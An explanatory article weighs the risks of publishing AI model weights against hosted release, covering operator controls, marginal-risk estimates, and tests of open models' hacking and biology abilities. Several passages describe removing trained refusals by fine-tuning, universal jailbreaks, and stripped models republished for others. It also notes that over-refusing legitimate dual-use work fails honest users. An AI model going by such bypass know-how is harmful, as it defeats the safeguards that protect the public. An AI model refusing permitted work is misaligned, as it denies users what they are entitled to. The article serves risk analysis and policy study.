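# Open or restricted release of powerful AI models: which is more dangerous, and do operators' controls produce safety or distrust?

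## What does it mean to open or to restrict a powerful AI model?

A company that has trained an AI model has to decide who may use it and in what form. It can make the model open-weight by publishing its weights, the numbers that make the model work, for anyone to download. Or it can keep the model closed, holding the weights on its own computers and letting customers reach the model only through an app or a programming interface, under rules the company sets and enforces. The Chinese companies Moonshot AI and DeepSeek have published the weights of leading models. OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some smaller models but keep their most capable systems closed, and Anthropic sells access to its Claude models without releasing the weights.

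People disagree sharply about whether open or restricted release does more harm. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can take them back, and criminals can download them as easily as researchers can. Critics of restricted release say that companies that guard their models also turn away honest users, breed distrust, and concentrate a great deal of power in a few hands. Much of this dispute depends on what a person can do with downloaded weights.

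### Weights, running and fine-tuning

A large language model is an enormous collection of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, an algorithm processes vast amounts of text and adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well enough to write like a person. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, in Scientific American, compares the weights to billions or trillions of dials. They hold most of what the model has learned, and anyone who has them, along with suitable hardware and software, can run the model.

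To run a model, a computer loads the weights into memory, turns the user's request into numbers, and calculates an answer from the two. The computer doesn't need to contact the developer, but a large model takes a lot of memory. At one byte per weight, the 405 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B fill 405 gigabytes, while a high-end NVIDIA H100 chip holds 80. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running it takes at least eight such chips, which cost about $200,000 without servers. At the original precision of two bytes per weight, and with the longest inputs the model accepts, the estimate rises to twelve chips and $300,000. Renting machines from a cloud company is often easier. A cut-down version of DeepSeek's R1, with 8 billion weights, runs on a personal computer.

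Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is at the upper end of the size range, with 2.8 trillion weights. Anyone can download it, though the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the download is 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends running the model on 64 or more specialised chips, so hardly anyone can run it at home.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It takes much less data and computing power than training from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A hospital can fine-tune a model to take medical notes, and speakers of a minority language can improve its grasp of their language. Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but the results of that training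 are stored in the weights, so someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model to stop refusing.

Many people loosely call any downloadable model "open source". Strictly, an open-source model comes with its code and enough information about its training data for outsiders to study and rebuild it, though researchers still disagree about how much disclosure that takes. The OECD's *AI openness* treats openness as a spectrum because a developer can release or withhold the code, documentation, data and weights separately. Moonshot did not release K3's complete training data, as Digital Trends reported in *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. Willison credits the company for consistently calling the model "open weight".

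### The levels of access

There are several arrangements between keeping a model secret and opening it fully. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) distinguishes seven levels of access, and Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale.

At the closed end, a developer uses the model internally and outsiders have no access to it. Some developers publish only a technical paper about such a model, which can still save a competent rival a lot of work. The next step is hosted access, where the model runs on the developer's servers and users send it requests through a chat app or, from their own programs, through an application programming interface (API). Developers sometimes give researchers a closer look at the system through an API, or let customers fine-tune a hosted copy. In all of these cases, the developer does not release the weights.

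With a vetted download, the model's weights leave the developer's servers. Applicants say who they are, accept terms of use, and receive the file if the developer approves. With public weights, anyone can download the file without applying. Full open source adds the training data and code, under a licence that puts no limits on use. Sources don't always agree on how to classify a model. Brammer counts BLOOM, a multilingual model that volunteer researchers built, as fully open, while Bengio and colleagues place it one step lower because its licence restricts some uses.

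A model's operator is the company that hosts it and decides who may use it and for what. The operator has controls beyond the refusals trained into the model's weights. It can log requests and limit how many a customer sends. It can run classifiers, separate programs that screen requests or answers and flag those they rate as dangerous. It can also send a flagged request to a weaker model, which is called a fallback. When Moonshot compared K3 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one coding benchmark, fallbacks occurred on 35% of Fable's tasks, which Moonshot concedes may have lowered Fable's score. A wrong refusal occurs when a legitimate request is flagged and the user gets no answer. Some operators run trusted-access programmes, which give vetted users abilities that the public version withholds.

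The table shows what the developer can still do at each level.

| Level of access | Example | Monitor use | Refuse requests | Ban a user | Patch a flaw | Withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Gopher (DeepMind) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted app or API | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted, with fine-tuning | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
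| Vetted download | OPT-175B (Meta) | No | Only through trained refusals, which users can remove | Only from further downloads | Only by offering a new version | No, copies remain |
| Public weights | DeepSeek R1 | No | As above | Only on paper, through the licence | As above | No, copies remain |
| Full open source | BLOOM, by Brammer's count | No | As above | No | As above | No, copies remain |

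Operators lose most of their control between the third row and the fourth. Solaiman and colleagues point out that an operator can block an API user at any time, whereas a copy on somebody's own hardware is hard or impossible to monitor. A host can also repair a flaw for all its users at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a repaired version, but Bengio and colleagues stress that it cannot make anyone install it. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model's page, which deters casual misusers but doesn't remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere.

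These same facts can be a user's main reason to choose a local copy. It stays the same and sends nothing to the developer, whereas a hosted model may change without notice, and its operator can see everything a customer types, including company secrets and medical histories.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model in mid-July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July, so the model went from restricted to open within a fortnight. When Willison wrote about it that day, OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, already offered K3 from seven providers. A customer banned by Moonshot on 26 July would have lost access to K3. From the next day, the same customer could have used another host, or rented chips and run the model without any host's oversight.

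Some control survives because so few people can run a model of this size. Most use of K3 will pass through some company's servers, and that company can monitor use and refuse requests much as Moonshot can, if it wants to. Moonshot also kept some legal control through its licence, which requires a business that hosts models for others, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Such a licence binds firms with a reputation and money to lose, but it seems unlikely to deter criminals.

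Closed weights can also be stolen or leaked. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, but they doubt that current security would stop the most capable attackers. A thief would get roughly the same access that an open release gives everyone, but to a stronger model and without whatever precautions the developer would have taken before publishing it.

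### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

In 2019 OpenAI took a middle course with its language model GPT-2, releasing it in stages. A small version with 124 million parameters came out in February, followed by larger ones up to the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. The pauses gave researchers time to study the model's uses and risks. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, vetting requests case by case. Brammer recounts that the weights leaked online one week after Meta began taking requests. That July Meta let anyone download Llama 2, including for commercial use, though its licence forbids using it to train other models.

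In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. In August OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. By the OECD's count, more than half of the foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build) on the market that year were open-weight. Moonshot later released the weights of Kimi K3. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 ranked behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but ahead of the other models compared. An independent British test found K3's hacking skills far behind the frontier (the most capable models of the time), according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Demand was so heavy that Moonshot, which is short of chips, stopped taking new subscriptions after three days. Such a shortage helps explain why a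 company might give its best product away. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets other companies use their own computers to spread the model.

Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones. This gap matters when judging a release's marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. If a closed model that anyone can rent already gives a would-be attacker the same help, an open release of equal ability adds less risk. Researchers call this help uplift, meaning how much a model raises someone's chance of completing a task compared with the tools they had before. The OECD and Bengio and colleagues both point out a weakness in judging releases by marginal risk, which is that many releases can each add an acceptably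 small risk but together increase the danger greatly.

### The letters of July 2026

K3 alarmed Washington as well as Silicon Valley. White House officials accused Moonshot of building it by distillation, which in this case meant training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Digital Trends found no public response from Moonshot to the accusation. The Trump administration weighed sanctions against Chinese labs, and some officials reportedly wanted to stop US companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

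Twenty-five companies and organisations, including NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Mozilla, published an open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July. OpenAI and Google signed within days, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August.

The signatories compare AI to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and much of the US military's computing. They expect AI to develop the same way, and want the United States to judge its leadership by how widely AI spreads through the economy rather than by who owns the best model. With open models, they argue, start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on an advanced model without training one themselves, and can use a cheap specialised model for routine work instead of paying frontier prices for everything.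 They say that competition among the many organisations adapting the same models, and among makers of chips, cloud services and applications, lowers prices and spreads the gains more widely. In their view, customers also avoid depending on one provider, keep control of their data and own what they build.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer can no longer control the weights after release and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They still oppose a ban because attackers already use advanced AI, and defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks.

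They also claim that openness may be one of the most important paths to safety. They argue that closed models are not inherently safe, because intruders can breach them, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If everyone depends on a few such models, each becomes a single point of failure. With open weights, many researchers can examine a model's behaviour, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. The signatories want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms" instead of an assumption that closed systems are safer.

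They ask policymakers to provide computing power for start-ups and researchers, to provide shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid restricting open models prematurely. They also defend distillation as a normal technique. They favor targeted legal and commercial remedies, not sweeping restrictions, when someone unlawfully extracts value from a closed model.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had not signed. His absence led critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, to accuse Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He also wrote that banning Chinese models in US businesses would address neither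 of the two things he fears.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, builds more powerful AI than the United States and uses it for permanent military superiority or to deeply repress its own people. This could happen whether or not anyone publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one that a lab trains in secret and gives only to the army. His secondary fear is that people use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models have serious alignment problems (roughly, that they pursue aims their developers did not intend). For these dangers, he thinks open weights potentially carry a higher risk than closed models, whatever country they come from, because guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply and nobody can withdraw a release. But legitimate US businesses are unlikely to be the ones doing the damage,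 so a rule for those businesses would shield American AI companies from competition without reducing the danger.

Instead of a ban, Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would look for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The tests should show whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger. He adds that testing would have to be global to work, so the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible, at least for biological weapons, because it is in China's interest too.

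Amodei agrees with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control, and strengthen competition at least for some uses. Like the signatories, he wants targeted remedies for distillation. But he disputes their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He gives the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while a defence takes years to roll out even in the best case, as the American vaccine programme Operation Warp Speed did during Covid.

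The two sides agree on more than the quarrel around them suggested. Neither wants a ban, and both accept that a release cannot be undone. They disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from wide access, and about when to act. The signatories would base protections on harms that have already occurred, while Amodei wants to test models for potential harms before release.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and belongs to the loose community that worries about superintelligent AI, took a neutral position in August in *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He is strongly drawn to openness. He argues that open weights are the only way an AI can truly be the user's property, and that if AI becomes central to the future, they could decide whether people live as "free yeomen" or as "corporate serfs". But he also thinks open weights make gatekeeping impossible, because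 anyone can retrain a published model to hack. He calls Anthropic's statement ambiguous because Anthropic praises open models without dangerous capabilities, while the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year.

Alexander is neutral because he thinks societies are much more willing to react to disasters than to prepare for them. He concludes that campaigners should use their influence on preventive measures only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. A takeover by a superintelligent AI meets that condition, since a clever enough adversary gives no warning. But Alexander doesn't think open weights add much to this risk. Nobody yet knows how to align AI, so hobbyists aren't undoing a solution that the big companies have found. If the companies did find one, he estimates that their models would be about six months ahead of the open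 ones, which would leave time to prepare.

Crime with open models fails his test because, if criminals use them for hacking, he expects billions of dollars in damage, then panic, then a ban, all long before the internet collapses. Bioterrorism scares him more, though he notes that the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. He reasons that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and that an early attack that kills two people would be enough to make the government crack down on open models. The best counterargument, which he raises himself, is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody may attempt an attack between those two points. He accepts this risk and expects that hacking will have alarmed people by then anyway.

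Alexander thinks open weights probably won't last. He would be shocked if defenders with open models prevented even the small disasters, but he thinks supporters of open weights have earned the chance to try. He also thinks a campaign against open weights now would fail and use up his side's goodwill.

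## How much danger does an open release add?

Judging a release by its marginal risk requires knowing what attackers could do without the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that correctly answers questions about viruses capable of causing a pandemic. Such information is also on the public internet, which makes the answers less alarming than they sound. Researchers who agree about what the model can do can still disagree about its danger if only some of them compare it with a web search.

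Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for making these comparisons explicit. They adapted the steps from threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. Their clearest case is fake sexual images of real people.

The analyst first names the threat, which here is mostly individuals and online groups making sexualised images of people they know or of public figures. The analyst then asks how bad the problem was before open models existed. People had used Photoshop for this for years, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Next, the analyst lists existing defences, such as platforms that delete the images and a non-profit that coordinates the deletions.

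The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models made things worse, and in this case they did. Somebody can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once that version circulates, people without any skill can use it. Companies can block such requests on closed image generators, but users of an open one can easily get round its guardrails, and there are documented victims. The fifth step is to consider how well society could defend itself against the added risk. The models run on a laptop or even a phone, so nobody can recall them, though websites can still remove versions made for this purpose. Finally, the analyst states what remains uncertain and what the analysis assumes. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models add considerable risk here and that good defences seem hard to find.

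The same steps lead to a different result for programs that search other software for security holes. Hackers had automated tools for this long before language models, and defenders can run the same tools on their own code first. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used an open model for this. A closed model might not have stopped them anyway, because an operator can't easily tell criminals from security staff, who also look for holes. Their rating of the added risk as low depends on two assumptions that each generation of models puts in doubt again: that defenders will keep better access to the best tools, and that better models will not tip the balance dramatically towards attackers.

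Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on dangers from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They stress that this doesn't make the studies wrong. But the six studies can't show on their own that open models increased the danger, or that the danger is small. Kapoor and colleagues also admit that the framework doesn't weigh a release's risks against its benefits and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

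### A formula with invented numbers

Kapoor and colleagues give no formula for marginal risk, but its definition suggests one. For each group of people who might misuse the model, the added harm would be the size of the group, times the change the model makes to each member's chance of success, times the harm that one success does. The marginal risk would be the total across all groups, minus the harm that defenders prevent because they have the model too.

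Added harm = sum over all groups of (number of attackers × change in chance of success × harm per success) − harm that defenders prevent

Suppose a company wants to publish a model that is good at hacking. Every number in this example is invented.

| Group | Number | Yearly chance of success without the model | Yearly chance with the model | Damage per success | Added damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
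| Amateurs | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | $200,000 | $4 million |
| Professional criminals | 500 | 20% | 22% | $2 million | $20 million |
| State hacking teams | 10 | 90% | 90% | $50 million | $0 |

Together, the groups do an extra $24 million of damage a year. Most of it comes from the professionals, even though the model barely changes their chance of success and triples the amateurs'. The state teams could already do what they wanted without the model. If defenders use the model to prevent $15 million of damage, the release adds a net $9 million.

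Small changes to the guesses make a large difference. If the model lifted the amateurs to 1.1% instead of 0.3%, the release would add $25 million in harm. If defenders prevented $30 million of damage instead of $15 million, the release would reduce total harm by $6 million. The baseline matters just as much. If a rival had published an almost equally good model a month before, most attackers and defenders would already be using that one. If the new model's effects on both groups were then only a tenth as large, it would add $900,000 in harm.

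Rare catastrophes are much harder to put into the formula. Suppose that 20 people in the world want to start a pandemic, that a model raises each one's chance of success by one in 100,000, and that a successful attempt would kill a million people. The model would then add 200 expected deaths. But no test can measure a change of one in 100,000, so the result depends almost entirely on a guess about that change.

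An analyst also has to decide who belongs in each group. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) argues that developers routinely leave this vague, which makes their tests hard to interpret or compare. Zhang wants them to specify an attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing.

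The groups also affect one another. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) divide potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. They point out that a professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and republish it for ordinary users to download. In the invented example, the amateurs' chance of success would then depend on what the professionals chose to share. Bengio and colleagues mention that attackers can also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, a danger that the table leaves out.

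### Many small additions

A regulator who accepts any release that adds less than $10 million of damage a year would accept the hypothetical model. The next company's model, compared with a world that already contains the first one, might add another $9 million and pass as well. Twenty such releases would raise yearly damage by $180 million, even though each one met the regulator's limit.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, after the frog that supposedly fails to notice slowly warming water. Its remedy is to set a stable level of tolerable risk before measuring marginal risk. In the example, the regulator might limit the total harm added by open models to $50 million a year. The sixth release would then exceed the limit, even though it is no worse than the first.

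That may seem unfair to the sixth company, and its complaint has some merit, because holding back its model while five similar ones are online prevents very little harm. Marginal risk is the right measure for one developer deciding about one model. But a government writing one rule for all developers is deciding about the whole series of models, so it has to look at the total risk, which nobody takes responsibility for when each developer justifies its release by pointing to the previous developer's model.

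Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether accumulated gains in ability should change the threshold for release. They also recommend the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for models well below them. But the best closed models keep improving too, so open models could become more dangerous every year and still qualify for the lighter checks.

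### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI used marginal risk to help decide whether to publish gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that a determined attacker would train those refusals away. They simulated this attack by training gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, first to stop refusing and then to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

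They compared the results with those of three open models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what a clever attacker might get from it. Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model reaches the "High" danger level in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help towards creating known biological threats. OpenAI had placed o3 below "High" in both fields.

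The extra training made a clear difference in biology, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, practical know-how that laboratory workers rarely write down, but scored lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. The retrained model did about as well as o3 on average in these tests, and three to five points better than R1-0528 with a web browser.

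The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open models, and its lead was statistically significant on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting. But Wallace and colleagues found that on most of the tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the version OpenAI meant to publish, which had no web browser. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

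The training barely improved the model's hacking. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, every model failed completely unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional ones. An attacker combing through public code in private might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses rather than a lack of hacking skill. The model managed its time badly, fumbled its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. Developers work hard to fix those weaknesses, so a later model could become a better hacker without anyone training it to hack.

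The comparison with open rivals was biased toward overstating the danger gpt-oss adds, because OpenAI retrained only its own model and tested the others as published. With the same retraining, the rivals might have done better, which would make the added danger even smaller. But the training data were fairly small and the tools simple, so a real attacker might get more out of the model than OpenAI did. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack. In the formula's terms, Wallace and colleagues measured something related to the change in an attacker's chance of success. They did not estimate how many attackers there are, how much harm one could do, or how much harm defenders would prevent.

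A study like this can reassure people only while the model does badly. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian parliamentarians in February 2026 that today's tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang also recounts that Anthropic admitted the same month that even extensive testing could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could at least monitor that model after release.

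The baseline for judging added danger also rises as developers release stronger models. OpenAI could call gpt-oss's addition small partly because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had already published strong models, and gpt-oss then became part of the baseline for the next developer. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could gradually reach the High level or beyond without any single large step, and urged developers to consider absolute risk as well. Capabilities were already high on the questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, where Zhang notes that the best models, open and closed, came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance.

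OpenAI's reassurance that gpt-oss stayed below o3 did not hold for later open models. On an index of general ability from the research institute Epoch AI, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, o3 scores 147.3, and Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published in April 2026, scores 151.6. The margins of error for K2.6 and o3 overlap, and the index doesn't measure skill in biology specifically. Still, open models had probably caught up with o3 in general ability within nine months of OpenAI's decision.

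### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated a gap of three months and 7 points. Individual scores are uncertain by several points either way, so the extra month may not reflect a real change.

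A four-month lag measures how old a closed model is when an open model matches it, not how long open models will take to reach today's frontier. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, explains the difference with Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2. In June 2026 it scored 51 on another general index, from the company Artificial Analysis, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't show when an open model will reach that score.

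The estimated gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, whose questions are secret, possibly because developers can prepare their models for questions they know. The private benchmarks may overstate the gap, because testers who want to protect their questions often run Chinese models through outside hosts, and some hosts run them badly. An average lag of anywhere between three and eight months seems consistent with all this. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, puts the gap at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

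General ability is a poor guide to particular dangers, so AISI also measured how far open models lag in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports how GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro did on 70 short tasks. The easiest suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest called for at least ten years in the field. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

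AISI then tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack by themselves. Its simulated company network, "The Last Ones", contains about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was never at the frontier of hacking.

AISI concluded that leading open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It considers the simulated networks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few of them. The networks also lack the active defenders and alarms of a well-protected company. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

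AISI notes that the estimate is based on past data. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had observed. As of July, nobody could tell whether open models would make similar jumps a few months after the closed ones.

An early clue came from Kimi K3, which AISI tested jointly with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the results. The two tests were The Last Ones and ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks.

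| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 was far behind the best closed models. It completed the entire simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed model did so in six or seven. But K3 was clearly ahead of GLM-5.2, which CAISI had judged was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out. For marginal risk, this comparison matters at least as much as the one with closed models. AISI judged that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone tells it to and gives it initial access.

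The Decoder offers a possible reason why K3 is worse at hacking than its general scores suggest. The White House alleges that Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If so, K3 would have learned little about advanced hacking from them, because Anthropic's classifiers block such requests. This explanation is speculative, but if it is right, an operator's controls can slow the spread of a dangerous skill to open models, as well as stopping individual customers from using it.

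On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models on an index of hacking ability, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This suggests that open models weren't about to catch up with closed ones. It doesn't show that the gap has widened since July, because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests.

### What users can get from the models

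For these comparisons, AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop the testers from developing attacks. A criminal may therefore have to choose between a stronger model that refuses to help and a weaker one that will.

The non-profit SaferAI judged the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relays a report by TechCrunch. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

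Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concludes that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". The formula supports this. If attackers' main alternative is a closed model that refuses them, their chance of success without the open model may be much lower than the closed model's ability suggests. An open model that trails by six months can then still add a lot of danger. For the same reason, Tse and colleagues argue that developers should treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

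But the comparison assumes that users cannot get round the closed model's refusals. The Next Web also reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that do this across many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anyone with a working jailbreak can use the stronger model until its operator fixes the flaw, and during that time an open release adds less danger. Kapoor and colleagues had already told analysts in 2024 to examine a closed model's defences instead of assuming that it is safe. Zero refusals is also not the same as harm, because many tasks in hacking and biology are legitimate work, and a model that refuses all of them fails honest users.

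Testers also have to consider where the model runs. A test through the maker's own interface measures the weights together with any filters the maker has added. A high refusal rate there would be poor evidence about the downloaded model, which comes without those filters. A refusal rate of zero is better evidence, since a model that refuses nothing with the filters in place is unlikely to refuse more without them.

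Filters can also hide a model's abilities, as SaferAI's unfinished test of Opus 4.7 shows. AISI avoided the makers' own services when it tested open models and found that safeguards barely interfered. V4-Pro refused a few tasks but complied after repeated attempts. Even these tests understate what a determined attacker could do with the weights. To estimate the worst case, testers would have to retrain the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

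### What a few months are worth

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. While only closed models have a new hacking skill, defenders with access to those models can look for flaws in their own systems and fix them before an open model gains the same skill. How much this helps depends on who gets access and how quickly they can act.

Open models can already carry out some attacks without matching the best closed models. After a programmer has written a fix for a security hole, the software's maker still has to ship it and users have to install it. Security fixes for the Firefox browser can be public before users receive the update. On 29 October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needs only one click from the victim. An attacker can see from the fix where the hole is, so the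 model doesn't have to be good enough to find it. Here, getting updates to users faster would protect them more than another month's lead for closed models. Many organisations are slow in any case, and Papadatos notes that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

A low price can also make up for a model's lack of skill. At the makers' advertised prices, a full-length run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker who can afford many attempts can use a model that succeeds only once in ten, as K3 did, at least where failed attempts don't raise an alarm.

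For amateurs, the delay may be longer than the headline figures, since most would need a host to run a model as large as K3. This obstacle doesn't last long either. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

A developer can lengthen the delay on purpose. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, report that it took more care with GLM-5.3. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access and offered it through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

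A delay of a few months matters much less in biology. If defences take years to roll out, as Amodei argues, the world would be hardly better prepared when an open model arrives half a year after a closed one. It is also unclear how long the delay in biology is. SaferAI's "few months" is the only one of these estimates that covers biology, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other skills. If models become able to help someone start a pandemic, a useful delay would have to last until the defences are ready, and all the measured lags are far shorter than that.

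## What misuse has been recorded with open and with closed models?

Tests show what a model could help someone do, but not how many people have tried it or whom they have harmed. For closed models, most of the evidence comes from the operators, who search their logs for misuse and publish some of what they find. Nobody keeps such logs for downloaded copies, so researchers rely on what turns up in public, mainly modified models, programs that use them, and illegal images.

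### Models without safeguards

Thousands of open models on Hugging Face no longer refuse dangerous requests, or never did. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) counted 11,598 of them in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. 10a Labs (2026) counted 3,471 originals in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. The two teams counted different things, so the lower figure doesn't show a decline.

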